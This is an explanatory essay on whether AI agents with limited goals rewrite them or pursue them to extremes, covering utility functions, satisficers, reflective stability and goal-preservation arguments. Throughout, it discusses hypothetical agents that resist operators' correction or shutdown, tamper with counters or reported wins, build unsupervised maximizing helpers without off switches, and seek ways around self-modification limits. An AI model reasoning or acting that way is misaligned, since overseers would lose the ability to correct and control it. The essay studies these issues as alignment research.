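# Limited goals in AI agents: whether the agent rewrites the goal or pursues it to extremes

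## The two failures, and how to describe the agent being judged

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about some outcome. The outcome can be open-ended, such as earning as much money as possible, or limited, such as booking one flight. Researchers who worry about very capable agents have long considered limited goals a possible safety measure, reasoning that an agent with little to gain has little reason to seize resources or resist its operators. One recurring objection is that the agent might not keep its limited goal. Another is that it might keep the goal but do enormous damage in pursuing it. Writers often treat these as the same objection, understandably, because the damage can look the same from outside.

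Suppose operators tell an agent to make ten paperclips, and the agent can write software, including a successor, which may be a rewritten version of itself or another agent. If the successor values every further paperclip without limit, the result is goal-content drift, a change in what the agent values, here from a limited goal to an unlimited one. Any factories the successor builds serve the new goal. Now suppose the goal never changes. The agent makes ten paperclips, counts them, and puts the chance that ten really exist at 99.99 percent rather than 100, because a camera may be faulty or a memory false. A second camera would raise that chance slightly, and a warehouse of spare paperclips and a guarded power station to keep the cameras running would each raise it slightly further. If nothing in the goal counts against building these things, the agent has some reason to build them all. This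 is extreme action, which means action whose use of resources or effect on the world is far out of proportion to the task.

An engineer who fears goal-content drift will try to protect the goal, for instance by having the agent check that any successor shares its values, or by denying it access to its own code. These measures don't help with the agent that builds power stations to guard its cameras, because its goal is intact. They only make the goal harder to correct later. For that agent, the engineer has to change the goal so that side effects count against a plan, limit how hard the agent searches for small improvements, or restrict what it can do.

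Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, similarly lists reflective stability, low impact and mild optimization as separate problems. Reflective stability is roughly whether an agent would keep its present design if it could change it. Low impact means carrying out a task with as few side effects as possible. A mildly optimizing agent asked to paint one car pink does so and stops, because it is not trying very hard to raise its car-painting score. A designer could solve any one of these problems and still face the others.

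The paper that did most to raise the worry about agents changing their goals mainly argued that capable agents would keep them. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) set out to rebut the assumption that "AI systems with harmless goals will be harmless". He argued that self-improving systems would come to represent their goals as explicit utility functions, and that almost all of them would then guard those functions against modification. The paper appeared in conference proceedings in February 2008, and Omohundro summarized the reasoning in a talk the following month, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). An agent that subtly alters its goals while editing its own code may behave badly, by its present standards, for its entire future. His example is a book-loving agent that acquires the goal of burning books, through a mutation or at the suggestion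 of a malicious arsonist. On this view, drift is an accident or an attack, and a competent agent takes precautions against it, except in a few odd cases. Anyone who claims that a limited goal will turn into an unlimited one therefore needs to explain why the agent would let that happen. In the talk's main example, a chess-playing robot breaks into other machines, copies itself and steals resources, although its only goal throughout is to play chess.

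The best-known version of the other worry comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage John Danaher quotes in a commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make a million paperclips and no more. A sensible Bayesian agent, which adjusts its probabilities to the evidence, never becomes completely certain that it has succeeded, so it should go on making paperclips to reduce the remaining chance of failure. Bostrom calls the general pattern "infrastructure profusion". *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the same chapter, retells the example with ten paperclips: once the agent has apparently made them, trying to become more certain is always worth more to it than stopping. The guide includes the research question of whether anyone can ask for ten paperclips without also asking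 for the whole universe to be used to make success slightly more likely.

### Utility, expected utility and the four axioms

Both stories rely on a notion of how much the agent values an outcome. Decision theorists express this with a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how desirable the agent finds it. The zero point and unit are arbitrary, as on a thermometer, but ratios between differences in utility stay the same whichever zero point and unit are used. For example, if zero, nine and ten paperclips have utilities 0, 9 and 10, then going from zero to nine matters nine times as much to the agent as going from nine to ten.

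Most choices have uncertain results, so the agent also needs a way to weigh outcomes by their chances. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, introduces the idea with a bet on a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails. Its expected monetary value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = £3. Expected utility works the same way, with utilities in place of money and the agent's own degrees of belief in place of known chances. For an act *a*,

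EU(*a*) = Σ Cr(*s*) × U(*s*ₐ),

where the sum runs over the possible states of the world *s*, Cr(*s*) is the agent's credence (its degree of belief) that *s* is the true state, and *s*ₐ is the outcome of doing *a* in that state. An expected-utility maximizer picks the act with the highest total. It need not do this arithmetic internally. For the purpose of prediction, Bales points out, it is enough that the system behaves as if it did.

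The usual case for modeling capable agents this way starts from the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, four conditions on preferences over prospects. A prospect is a probability distribution over outcomes, such as a 10 percent chance of no paperclips and a 90 percent chance of twenty. Bales uses the following version of the axioms.

- Completeness: for any prospects A and B, the agent prefers A, prefers B, or is indifferent between them. It never finds two prospects simply incomparable.
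- Transitivity: if the agent finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then it finds A at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then it prefers some gamble between A and C to having B for certain, provided the chance of A is high enough, and it prefers B for certain to some other gamble between A and C in which the chance of C is high enough.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, then it also prefers a gamble that yields A with probability *p* and C otherwise to a gamble that yields B with probability *p* and C otherwise, whatever C is and for every *p* strictly between 0 and 1.

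A mathematical result called a representation theorem connects these four conditions to the formula. If an agent's preferences satisfy all of them, it acts as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function, but the theorem doesn't specify which one. An agent that wants no more than ten paperclips can satisfy the conditions, and so can an agent that always wants another.

The standard argument that an agent should satisfy them uses a money pump, a series of trades that the agent accepts one by one but that together guarantee it a loss. In Omohundro's illustration, an agent prefers being in Memphis to being in New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. These preferences violate transitivity, and the agent will drive in circles, using up time and energy without ever improving its position by its own standards. If it starts in Chicago and pays a dollar for each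 move, it goes to New York, then to Memphis, then back to Chicago, where it is three dollars poorer and willing to go round again.

Coherence arguments are arguments that an agent whose preferences break certain axioms can be led into a sure loss or will make choices that are worse by its own standards. Drawing on work by Johan Gustafsson, Bales finds money pumps in the literature for three of the four axioms: completeness, transitivity and independence. The one for completeness is disputed for artificial agents. Nobody has produced a money pump for continuity. The closest example is an agent that will pay a penny to avoid a 10 percent risk of some bad outcome, and will pay the same to avoid a 1 percent risk, a 0.01 percent risk, or any smaller risk. This seems unwise, but the agent never suffers a guaranteed loss, because each penny buys some protection.

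The penny case is easy to confuse with that of the paperclip agent and its cameras. An agent that satisfies continuity stops paying for extra certainty once the remaining risk is small enough, provided that paying lowers its utility. The ten-paperclip agent can satisfy every axiom and still build power stations, because building them doesn't lower its utility.

### What an agent would approve of becoming

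The axioms describe preferences at a given moment, but goal-content drift concerns agents that can change themselves. The literature has two further terms for such agents. An agent is reflectively consistent if it approves of staying as it is, though it may approve of other designs too. It is reflectively stable, which is a stronger condition, if it prefers to keep its present design when given the chance to change itself.

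A threshold satisficer shows the difference between reflective consistency and reflective stability. It accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a set level. Suppose the level is nine expected paperclips and the agent is deciding what kind of successor to build. A successor with its own design would make 9.5 paperclips on average, and a successor that maximizes would make forty thousand. Both exceed nine, so the agent would approve either successor. It is reflectively consistent because it is willing to remain a satisficer, but nothing in its way of choosing steers it away from the maximizer, so it is not reflectively stable. A paperclip maximizer, by contrast, would ordinarily reject any successor that cared about something else, because that successor would make fewer paperclips.

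*Reflective stability*, a short reference entry that uses the same pair of agents, adds that an agent is stable or unstable *in some regard*. The paperclip maximizer is stable in what it values, but it may be very willing to replace its planning software, memory and hardware. Omohundro expects it to want to, because a more efficient algorithm permanently improves its performance. Similarly, a satisficer that turns itself into a maximizer of the same utility function keeps what it values but changes how it chooses. Armstrong, in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argues that satisficers have an easy reason to do this. Whether this change counts as drift depends on which part of the agent was supposed to stay fixed, which has to be written down beforehand.

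### Goal content, decision rule, options

So the first step in any diagnosis is to describe three things separately: the agent's goal content, its decision rule, and the options open to it. Goal content is what the agent values, written as a utility function over outcomes. The decision rule is how it chooses, given its utilities and beliefs. For example, it might take the option with the highest expected utility, or any option whose expected utility is above a threshold. An argument about limited goals that mixes up these three things can seem to show one failure when it shows the other, or neither.

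The first thing to settle about goal content is what the utility function depends on. Omohundro's chess robot presumably contains a register that records how many games it has won. If its utility depends on the number in the register, its best plan is to increase that number without playing chess, whereas it gains nothing by tampering if its utility depends on games actually won. The same goes for paperclips and a paperclip counter. An agent that starts tampering with its counter may seem to have changed its goal, when its goal was a high reading all along.

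The label "maximizer" or "satisficer" only partly describes an agent's decision rule. It also matters whether the rule applies to single moves or to whole plans, and what the agent does when several options pass.

The options entry tends to get the least attention. An agent that cannot alter its code or build a successor cannot cause its own drift, although its developers might still change its goal by further training. An agent with one bench, wire for twelve paperclips and a timer that cuts the power at six o'clock cannot take extreme action, whatever its utility function. Arbital lists this as one advantage of limited tasks, since they do not need the most powerful agent possible and designers can in principle limit its power to what the task requires. Omohundro is much less hopeful about restrictions on self-modification. He argues that if changing its code would serve its goals, a sufficiently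 intelligent agent will look for a way around any barrier, perhaps by building a proxy to run the computations that it cannot run itself. He has very powerful systems in mind, and his warning does not necessarily apply to weaker ones. It is still a good reason to list the options the agent could reach with effort, as well as those its designers meant to allow.

Someone who has only watched an agent act can usually fill in the entries in more than one way. Bales points out that any behavior can be modeled as expected-utility maximization if one can freely choose both the probabilities and the utilities. A bare statement that a system maximizes expected utility therefore predicts nothing. Suppose the ten-paperclip agent has opened a second factory. It may now value paperclips without limit, or it may value ten and be protecting against a fire. To tell these apart, an observer needs other evidence,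 such as knowledge of how the designers built the agent, or its behavior in other choices where the two descriptions predict different things.

### Five utility functions for one paperclip agent

We can write five candidate goals as utility functions of *n*, the number of paperclips that exist at the end of the day.

The simplest is *n* itself, which rises by one unit per paperclip without limit. The second is *n*/(*n*+1), which is 0 for no paperclips, 1/2 for one and 9/10 for nine, and approaches 1 without reaching it. The third is min(*n*, 9), which rises by one unit per paperclip up to nine and then stays constant. The fourth is a step function, which is 1 if there is at least one paperclip and 0 otherwise. The fifth peaks at a target and falls on both sides, such as 1/(1 + |*n* − 9|), which is 1 at nine paperclips, 1/2 at eight or ten, and 1/11 at nineteen.

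Four of the five are bounded, meaning that their values never exceed some finite number. It is tempting to conclude that four of the five are limited goals, and the second function shows why that is wrong. Going from *n* to *n*+1 paperclips changes its value by

(*n*+1)/(*n*+2) − *n*/(*n*+1) = 1/((*n*+1)(*n*+2)),

which is positive for every *n*. The tenth paperclip adds 1/110. The millionth adds about one part in a trillion, and an agent with this goal still prefers having it to not having it. So *n*/(*n*+1) is bounded and yet open-ended: more is always at least slightly better. Min(*n*, 9), the step and the peak are satiable, in the sense that some attainable outcome satisfies them completely, so that no outcome is better. Arbital builds this requirement into its notion of a task, where the agent's preference for a finished state should not keep climbing as it puts in more effort.

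If there is only enough matter for some vast number N of paperclips, then the function *n* can never exceed N in practice, and N paperclips would satisfy even this goal completely. But making that many would use up all the available matter, including the matter people are made of. When people hope that satiable goals will be safe, they mean goals that modest means can satisfy.

For each function, the table gives the expected utility of three prospects: nine paperclips for certain, ten for certain, and a 10^-100 chance of 10^101 paperclips and otherwise none.

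| Utility function | Bounded? | Satiable or open-ended | Sure 9 | Sure 10 | Long shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *n* | no | open-ended | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| *n*/(*n*+1) | yes | open-ended | 0.9 | about 0.909 | about 10^-100 |
| min(*n*, 9) | yes | satiable | 9 | 9 | 9 × 10^-100 |
| 1 if *n* ≥ 1, otherwise 0 | yes | satiable | 1 | 1 | 10^-100 |
| 1/(1 + \|*n* − 9\|) | yes | satiable | 1 | 0.5 | about 0.1 |

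Numbers are comparable only within a row, because each function has its own scale. The table separates two things that "limited" might mean, refusing long shots at huge prizes and not wanting more beyond some amount. A maximizer with utility *n* prefers the long shot to a sure nine. The other four refuse it because their utilities are bounded. When no prize can be worth more than some fixed amount, a tiny chance of a prize is worth almost nothing. But an agent with bounded utility can still want more. The *n*/(*n*+1) agent prefers a sure ten to a sure nine. It will even give up nine paperclips in hand for a 95 percent chance of a million and a 5 percent chance of none, because the gamble has an expected utility of about 0.95, against 0.9 for the nine. The agent with min(*n*, 9) declines the same gamble, because its expected utility is 0.95 × 9 = 8.55, against 9 for the nine in hand.

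Unlike the other satiable functions, the peaked function penalizes surplus. A commenter on Armstrong's post proposed something similar, a utility of 1 when the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11 and 0 otherwise. The commenter observed that this agent would have a reason not to become a paperclip maximizer, since a maximizer would overshoot the range. An agent whose utility stops rising at nine paperclips has no such reason, because it is indifferent to surplus. Neither function gives the agent a reason to avoid harming the world while it makes sure it has the right number of paperclips.

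### A cap on utility and a threshold on expected utility

Two different agents could be described as "content with nine paperclips". A bounded maximizer has the goal min(*n*, 9) and maximizes its expected value, E[min(*n*, 9)], so the limit is in its goal. A threshold satisficer has the open-ended goal *n* but accepts any option with E[*n*] of at least 9, so the limit is in its decision rule. Both agents would accept nine certain paperclips, so that choice doesn't show which kind of agent is being judged.

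The long shot's expected number of paperclips is 10^-100 × 10^101 = 10, which meets the satisficer's threshold of 9. The satisficer may therefore accept a gamble that will almost certainly leave it with nothing. It could also take the guaranteed nine, which meets the threshold too, whereas a maximizer of E[*n*] would have to gamble. The bounded maximizer caps the number of paperclips at nine before averaging, so it values the gamble at only 9 × 10^-100 and chooses the guaranteed nine.

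All of this comes down to whether the cap sits inside or outside the expectation. Inside, it gives E[min(*n*, 9)]. Outside, it gives min(E[*n*], 9), which is 9 for the long shot and 9 for the sure nine. The slip is easy to make. The commenter on Armstrong's post who proposed the range from 8 to 11 objected that a satisficer's contentment ought to be part of its utility function, and first offered as a repair a utility of 9 whenever the expected number of paperclips is at least 9, and the expected number itself otherwise. That is min(E[*n*], 9) again. It is not a utility function over outcomes, because an expectation is a fact about the agent's beliefs, and an agent that went by it would be as open to the long shot as before. (The commenter did concede that the formula was less than ideal.)

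Another commenter showed the same confusion with less extreme numbers, assuming that a satisficer would choose a certain twenty paperclips over a 90 percent chance of an astronomically large number and a 10 percent chance of none. A bounded maximizer with a cap of nine would choose the twenty, because that option scores 9 and the gamble scores 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, but a threshold satisficer finds both options good enough.

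The capped agent seems the safer of the two so far, but it handles uncertainty less well. E[min(*n*, 9)] can never be greater than 9, and it equals 9 only when the agent is completely sure of having at least nine paperclips. Armstrong gives the example of a satisficer with a target of 9 that becomes 90 percent sure of having built ten paperclips. Its expected number is 9, so it is done. The bounded maximizer in the same position has an expected utility of 8.1. At 99 percent confidence it would have 8.91, and at 99.99 percent, 8.9991. Each further check on the count is worth something to it, though less and less. Armstrong therefore credits the satisficer with avoiding two problems: it does not keep building, as an agent with unbounded utility would, or obsessively recount, as an agent with bounded utility would.

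According to Danaher's account of the book, Bostrom considers a limit in each of these places. A designer could put the limit in the goal by asking for a quantity or a range of paperclips, but the agent would then keep checking whether it had succeeded. Or the designer could let the agent stop once success is, say, 95 percent probable. If the agent's utility is 1 when it succeeds and 0 when it fails, this is a threshold on expected utility, because expected utility then equals the probability of success. The threshold ends the checking and also rules out the long shot, whose probability of success is tiny. Bostrom objects that nothing guarantees the agent will reach 95 percent by a method that a human would find natural.

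That objection would apply to almost any threshold rule, since a threshold determines which plans are acceptable but not which of them the agent carries out. Bending some wire at the bench and taking over a factory may both be acceptable. Several of Armstrong's readers noticed this gap, and one complained that a satisficing agent "isn't well-defined" until someone says what it does when it has two ways to meet its target. A description of the agent should therefore include its tie-breaking rule as well as its threshold. An agent that chooses the acceptable plan that uses the fewest resources will probably stay at the bench, while one that chooses the plan with the most expected paperclips is a maximizer whenever any plan meets the threshold.

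## Checking whether the agent would rewrite its goal

Once the agent's goal content, decision rule and options are written down, the next step is to check whether such an agent would give itself, or a successor, a different goal. The main reason to expect that it wouldn't is the goal-preservation argument. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that an agent is more likely to achieve its current goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to them. For an agent deciding whether to install a particular successor, the argument has four steps.

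1. The agent predicts what the successor would do, taking into account that the successor will choose by its own goals.
2. The agent scores the predicted outcomes with the utility function it has at the moment of deciding.
3. A successor with other goals will sometimes pick outcomes that score lower on that function than the ones a same-goal successor of equal ability would have picked. Unless having the other goals brings some separate advantage, it will never do better.
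4. So the successor with other goals has a lower expected utility, or at best an equal one, and the agent has no reason to prefer it.

Suppose an agent whose utility is min(*n*, 9), where *n* is the number of paperclips, is considering a successor whose utility is *n*. It expects the successor to choose between twenty paperclips for certain and a gamble with a 90 percent chance of a million and a 10 percent chance of none. The successor would gamble, because the gamble's expected value is 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000 paperclips, compared with 20. Under the agent's current goal, the gamble is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 and the certain twenty are worth 9. A successor that kept this goal would take the twenty, so the agent declines the rewrite.

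The agent doesn't need to be sure that this choice will come up. If it gives the choice any positive probability *q*, the rewrite lowers its expected utility by 0.9*q*, as measured by its current goal. The argument also works in the other direction. An agent that values *n* would refuse to become one that values min(*n*, 9), because that successor would take the twenty and give up an expected 899,980 paperclips. So by this argument, an agent has reason to keep whichever goal it already has, and a limited goal is no more fragile than an unlimited one. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a page on Omohundro's website, describes a similar case in which a chess robot resists someone's attempt to add checkers to its utility function, because it would then play less chess.

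Bostrom applies the argument only to final goals, the ones an agent pursues for their own sake. An agent that wants nine paperclips may drop the subgoal of buying wire once it finds a box of wire in a cupboard, and an observer should not count that as goal drift. A software agent can copy itself or move to other hardware, so Bostrom thinks keeping its goals may matter more to it than keeping any particular body or program running.

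### When the present goal recommends a change

Bostrom lists four situations in which a successor's goals bring advantages apart from the choices the successor makes. First, other agents may be able to read an agent's goals and may only make deals with one that values keeping its word. Second, other agents may simply prefer that it have certain goals. Third, the agent may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. Fourth, part of a utility function may take more resources to store than it is ever likely to be worth. *Rational agents have universal drives* adds the cases of a very poor system that accepts payment for promoting a marketer's products and a defeated military system that agrees to changes because it would otherwise be destroyed.

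*Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft paper by the philosopher Gallow, gives a stranger example. An agent wants only to press the left of two buttons as often as possible, but pressing it makes the agent want to press the right one instead. The best way for the agent to pursue its goal is then to change it. Gallow still finds that rational choice is biased towards keeping one's desires, even if those desires were picked at random, but this bias alone only makes keeping them more likely than not.

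None of these cases has a general tendency to turn limited goals into unlimited ones. Saving storage space might do so in principle. An agent that expects never to see a tenth paperclip has no use for the cap in min(*n*, 9), and deleting it leaves *n*. But the cap takes up so little memory that deleting it would rarely justify even a small risk of being wrong about the tenth paperclip.

### Three ways to evaluate a rewrite

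The second step of the argument is easy to pass over, because it seems obvious that an agent would use the goal it has. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, showed how much depends on it. In their model, an agent acts in a series of time steps. Each action has two parts: something the agent does in the world, and a choice of the policy (the rule for picking actions) or the utility function that it will have at the next step. Each step yields a utility *u* between 0 and 1, and later steps count for less by a discount factor γ, which is also between 0 and 1. The total is

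*u*₁ + γ*u*₂ + γ²*u*₃ + …,

where *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on are the utilities of successive steps. It can never exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9.

Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent, which differ in which utility function they use to evaluate the future and in how they predict their own later choices.

| Agent | Utility function applied to later steps | Predicted later choices | Attitude to rewriting itself |
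|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the one it will have by then | those of its present policy (the result also holds for its rewritten one) | seeks a goal that everything satisfies |
| Ignorant | the present one | those of its present policy, even after a rewrite | indifferent, so it may damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | the present one | those of the rewritten policy | accepts only rewrites that cost nothing by its present goal |

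The running example is a chess program that communicates through a text interface. A bug in the interface lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. A hedonistic agent will submit the command because this gives it the highest possible total, 1/(1 − γ), whatever happens on the board. A realistic agent predicts that its future self would no longer care about winning and would win fewer games. That outcome is worse by its current goal, so it does not submit the command. An ignorant agent also judges by its current goal, but it predicts that it will keep playing good chess after any rewrite, so it is indifferent between harmless and ruinous edits.

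An agent that removed the cap on its utility function to get more utility, as some people expect, would be reasoning hedonistically. Twenty paperclips score 20 on *n* and only 9 on min(*n*, 9), but an agent that chose its goal by the size of the score would do better still with a function that returns a billion for an empty bench. The paper's model avoids such comparisons by keeping every utility function between 0 and 1, and there the hedonistic agent ends up with a goal that any outcome satisfies. That agent may still be dangerous. In the worst case that Everitt and colleagues describe, it cares only about surviving to go on enjoying its perfect score, and it might be hard to stop. In milder cases it doesn't mind being shut down.

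For realistic agents, Everitt and colleagues prove that if the first policy is optimal, every policy the agent later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function. The agent may still change itself, for example to compute faster. Hibbard had already shown, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), that a self-modifying agent would not change its utility function, but he assumed that the agent modifies itself only when the change is a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues drop that assumption and let the agent break ties in any way.

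The theorem rests on several other assumptions:

- The agent always finds the best action, and it knows what each modification would do to it.
- Neither its beliefs about the world nor its utilities respond to the modification itself. This excludes most of Bostrom's exceptions, in which somebody notices the agent's goals or the goals take up costly memory.
- Nobody else edits the agent.

The first assumption matters a good deal for real systems. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) found in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* that the guarantee fails for agents that sometimes choose slightly worse actions. On the other hand, the model allows the agent to make almost any modification at any time. The agent can't adopt *n* itself as a new utility function, because utilities must lie between 0 and 1. But it can still switch to a policy that behaves like a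 paperclip maximizer's, and the theorem covers such a switch.

A realistic agent may still tamper with its inputs, as an agent would if it valued a high reading on a paperclip counter. Everitt and colleagues note that their chess agent might rewrite the chessboard program to report wins that never happened. They also point out that a realistic agent will resist designers who want to fix a mistake in its original goal. Goal preservation is therefore desirable only if the agent's limited goal is the right one.

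### Does a rational agent have to judge by its present goal?

In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), the philosophers Southan, Ward and Semler argue that it is not irrational for an agent to abandon a goal. The agent takes the means to the goal while it has it, and has no duty to do so once the goal is no longer its own, so it never has a goal that it fails to pursue. In an online discussion of the paper, one of the three explained that they were claiming only that changing goals would break no rule of instrumental rationality, which concerns only whether an agent takes suitable means to its ends. They were not predicting that AI systems would change their goals.

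One critic in the discussion replied with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose interest and never finish. The critic thinks Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall at that point and knows her choice will prevent it.

I would put the disagreement down to different pictures of what having a goal involves, and another commenter's example brings this out.

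An agent can choose between two actions that would each produce ten paperclips, but one would also make it want cakes instead from then on. If the agent's goal concerns only the next state of the world, the two actions are equally good and it may take either. If its goal concerns all the paperclips made over its lifetime, it avoids the action that changes the goal, because it would stop making paperclips. The paperclip agent's utility functions depend on how many paperclips exist at the end of the day, whether or not the agent still cares about them by then, so the goal-preservation argument holds for this agent. But Southan, Ward and Semler give good reasons not to assume that every system with a goal is like this.

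### When the goal is already satisfied

The fourth step allows for a tie, which can happen when a goal is satiable. Suppose the min(*n*, 9) agent is certain that nine paperclips will exist at the end of the day whatever it does. By the agent's current goal, a successor with the same goal, one that values *n* without limit, and one that values cakes all score 9. The agent therefore has no reason to install an unlimited successor or to refuse one.

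The theorem for realistic agents does not rule out drift once the goal is satisfied for good. It guarantees only that later policies are as good as the first by the original goal, and at that point all policies are equally good, including a paperclip maximizer's. Hibbard's agent would stay as it is, because it changes itself only for a strict improvement. A satisfied agent therefore keeps its goal only if it has a tie-breaking rule such as "change nothing unless it helps". Without one, a bug or a stranger's suggestion could change the goal. The agent would also let its operators correct it, because correction would be no worse by its original goal.

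Complete certainty about the count is hard to reach, so this exact case may be rare. A deadline produces the same indifference without requiring certainty. If the goal concerns the number of paperclips at six o'clock, then at one minute past six no action can change the score, even if the agent doesn't know whether it made four paperclips or nine. Even before six, it is indifferent to anything a successor does after six, except where that affects the count at six. A designer who sets a deadline to keep a task small should therefore also specify what happens afterwards, for example that the agent and everything it has started shut down.

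A satisfied agent that is indifferent to changing its goal could adopt an unlimited one. Its indifference doesn't make this likely, though, because it has no more reason to pick an unlimited goal than any other.

### An unlimited helper for a limited goal

A bounded maximizer that is not yet certain of success can have a reason to create an agent with an unlimited goal. Suppose the min(*n*, 9) agent can build one of two helpers. The first makes nine paperclips and stops. Some might be defective, so the chance that nine good ones exist at the end of the day is 0.99. The second has the unlimited goal *n* and makes as many as it can, which raises the chance of at least nine good ones to 0.999. Assume for simplicity that a failure leaves no good paperclips. The first helper is then worth 0.99 × 9 = 8.91 to the builder and the second is worth 0.999 × 9 = 8.991, so the builder chooses the second.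 The extra paperclips can't raise its score above 9, but they make it more likely that at least nine are good.

This seems to contradict the earlier example, in which the same agent refused an unlimited successor. The difference lies in what the agent expects the successor to face. Suppose there is a probability *q* that the second helper will have to choose between the sure twenty and the 90 percent chance of a million. It would gamble, leaving the builder with 8.1 instead of 8.991. The second helper is then worth

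8.991 − 0.891*q*,

which is more than 8.91 as long as *q* is below 1/11. So this builder accepts the unlimited helper if it thinks the gamble has less than a one in eleven chance of coming up, and otherwise prefers the helper that stops at nine.

For the unlimited helper to be the better choice, the builder must also be unable to easily make a helper that values min(*n*, 9) and plans just as well. That limited helper could make spare paperclips as insurance too, and it would turn down the gamble, so it would serve the builder's goal at least as well. The limited helper might be harder to make, perhaps because an unlimited one is already available, or is simpler to program and less likely to break. How often that would be true is an engineering question outside the scope of the goal-preservation argument.

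If the builder does choose the unlimited helper, nothing in its goal tells it to include an off switch. A switch that misfires once in ten thousand days and stops production too early would cost the builder 0.0009 in expected utility, and in return it would prevent only harms that the builder doesn't count. A commenter on *Satisficers want to become maximisers* raised this worry about agents that stop once they have enough. An easy way to get enough is often to build a "maximising resource-gathering minion", which may carry on unsupervised after its builder is content. Tyler, in *Stopping Superintelligence*, an essay on agents that don't object to being switched off, proposes that an agent should treat its minions as part of its own body and make sure that they are switched off with it. (A threshold satisficer may also build a maximizer, as Arbital's *Mild optimization* points out, but because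 its decision rule permits it.)

The builder still values min(*n*, 9), and it used that function to choose a helper that makes as many paperclips as possible. Someone who arrives after the helper has started work could mistake this for a change in the builder's goal of making nine paperclips. Locking the builder's utility function would not have stopped it from choosing this helper. A ban on building agents with other goals might help, though the builder would have a reason to look for ways around it.

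If the builder overwrites itself with the helper's program instead of running the helper alongside, the remaining system has a new goal. This is goal-content drift, and overwriting itself was a good choice under the old limited goal. An investigator therefore needs to find out both what the agent valued when it made that choice and what the running system values now.

If the builder is still running, how it treats the helper can show whether the builder's own goal has changed. Suppose the helper is about to stake all the paperclips, including the first nine, on a 90 percent chance of a million. A builder that still values min(*n*, 9) will try to stop the helper, because the gamble would lower the builder's expected utility. A builder that has come to value *n* will let the helper go ahead.

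## Checking for a change of decision rule that looks like a change of goal

If only a threshold in its decision rule keeps an agent from making paperclips without limit, the agent can remove the threshold and start doing so without changing its goal. A threshold satisficer whose utility is the number of paperclips, *n*, is such an agent, because it ranks a million paperclips above nine even if nine would satisfy it. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Stuart Armstrong argued that if such an agent can rewrite itself, becoming a maximizer is a very easy way to reach its threshold.

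### Armstrong's inequality

The argument compares two agents that have the same utility function *U* and differ only in how they choose:

E(*U*, given that a maximizer of *U* exists) ≥ E(*U*, given that a satisficer of *U* exists).

A satisficer will sometimes settle for less than the best option. Suppose it has found a strategy that would reach its threshold. It could also reach the threshold by rewriting itself as a maximizer, which could then carry out the same strategy or a better one. If the strategy is complicated and the rewrite is simple, as Armstrong expects for a self-improving agent, the rewrite is easier. He concluded that, without very well programmed rules against this move, people should assume that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers.

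The inequality assumes that both agents have the same options and information, and that the maximizer finds the best option. It can also fail if other agents penalize maximizers for being maximizers, which Armstrong allows as an exception. This exception matters only when others can tell which kind of agent they face and treat the two differently. One commenter suggested that a satisficer might make modest demands rather than try to take over the world, because a takeover attempt would arouse opposition, but a maximizer would make the same demands if they had the highest expected utility.

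Even where the inequality holds, it implies only that becoming a maximizer is acceptable whenever staying a satisficer is, which is weaker than implying that the agent wants to become one. A commenter asked why a satisficer with good enough prospects wouldn't stay as it was. The reply was that becoming a maximizer would meet the threshold, while staying a satisficer might not. If staying did meet it, the agent would be content to remain a satisficer forever and would never get anything done.

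The remaining possible motive is that the rewrite is easy, but a threshold rule doesn't rank acceptable options by ease. Ease matters if the agent examines options one at a time and stops at the first that meets the threshold. According to *Aspiration-based Q-Learning* (2023), a report on experiments with non-maximizing agents, Herbert Simon defined satisficing this way when he introduced the term to economics in 1956. Such an agent might find "become a maximizer" early if it examines simple plans first, but might never reach it if it starts with familiar plans, such as bending wire.

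### The game show

BruceyB, a commenter whom Armstrong thanks in the post, gave an example that doesn't depend on ease. Sally, a satisficer with utility *n* and a threshold of 9, is on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down, she gets 10.

Before the toss, Sally predicts what she would do after winning. As a satisficer she would take the 9, because it meets her threshold. Her expected utility is therefore

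½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5,

which is too low. A maximizer would turn down the 9 and get 10. If Sally becomes a maximizer, her expected utility is

½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9,

which is just enough. She rewrites herself before the coin lands.

After a win, both 9 and 10 paperclips would meet her threshold, so the result depends on how she breaks ties. If she would turn down the 9 with probability *r*, her expected utility before the toss is 8.5 + *r*/2, which reaches 9 only if *r* is 1. Choosing at random between the two prizes would give her 8.75. Becoming a maximizer would ensure that she turns down the 9, but so would raising her threshold to 10 or adding a rule against accepting first offers. The case therefore gives Sally a motive to change her decision rule, but her current rule gives her no reason to prefer becoming a maximizer over these smaller changes.

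BruceyB was answering someone who had asked why a good satisficer wouldn't act like a maximizer when that worked best, without rewriting itself. Sally can't do this because she judges each move separately. A satisficer that chose a whole plan before the toss and stuck to it would hold out. Another commenter connected this with updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan it would have chosen at the outset, whatever it has learned since. Armstrong concluded that a satisficer of this kind would already behave like a maximizer in many situations. If it couldn't be sure of working out every correct plan in advance, it might also rewrite itself as a precaution.

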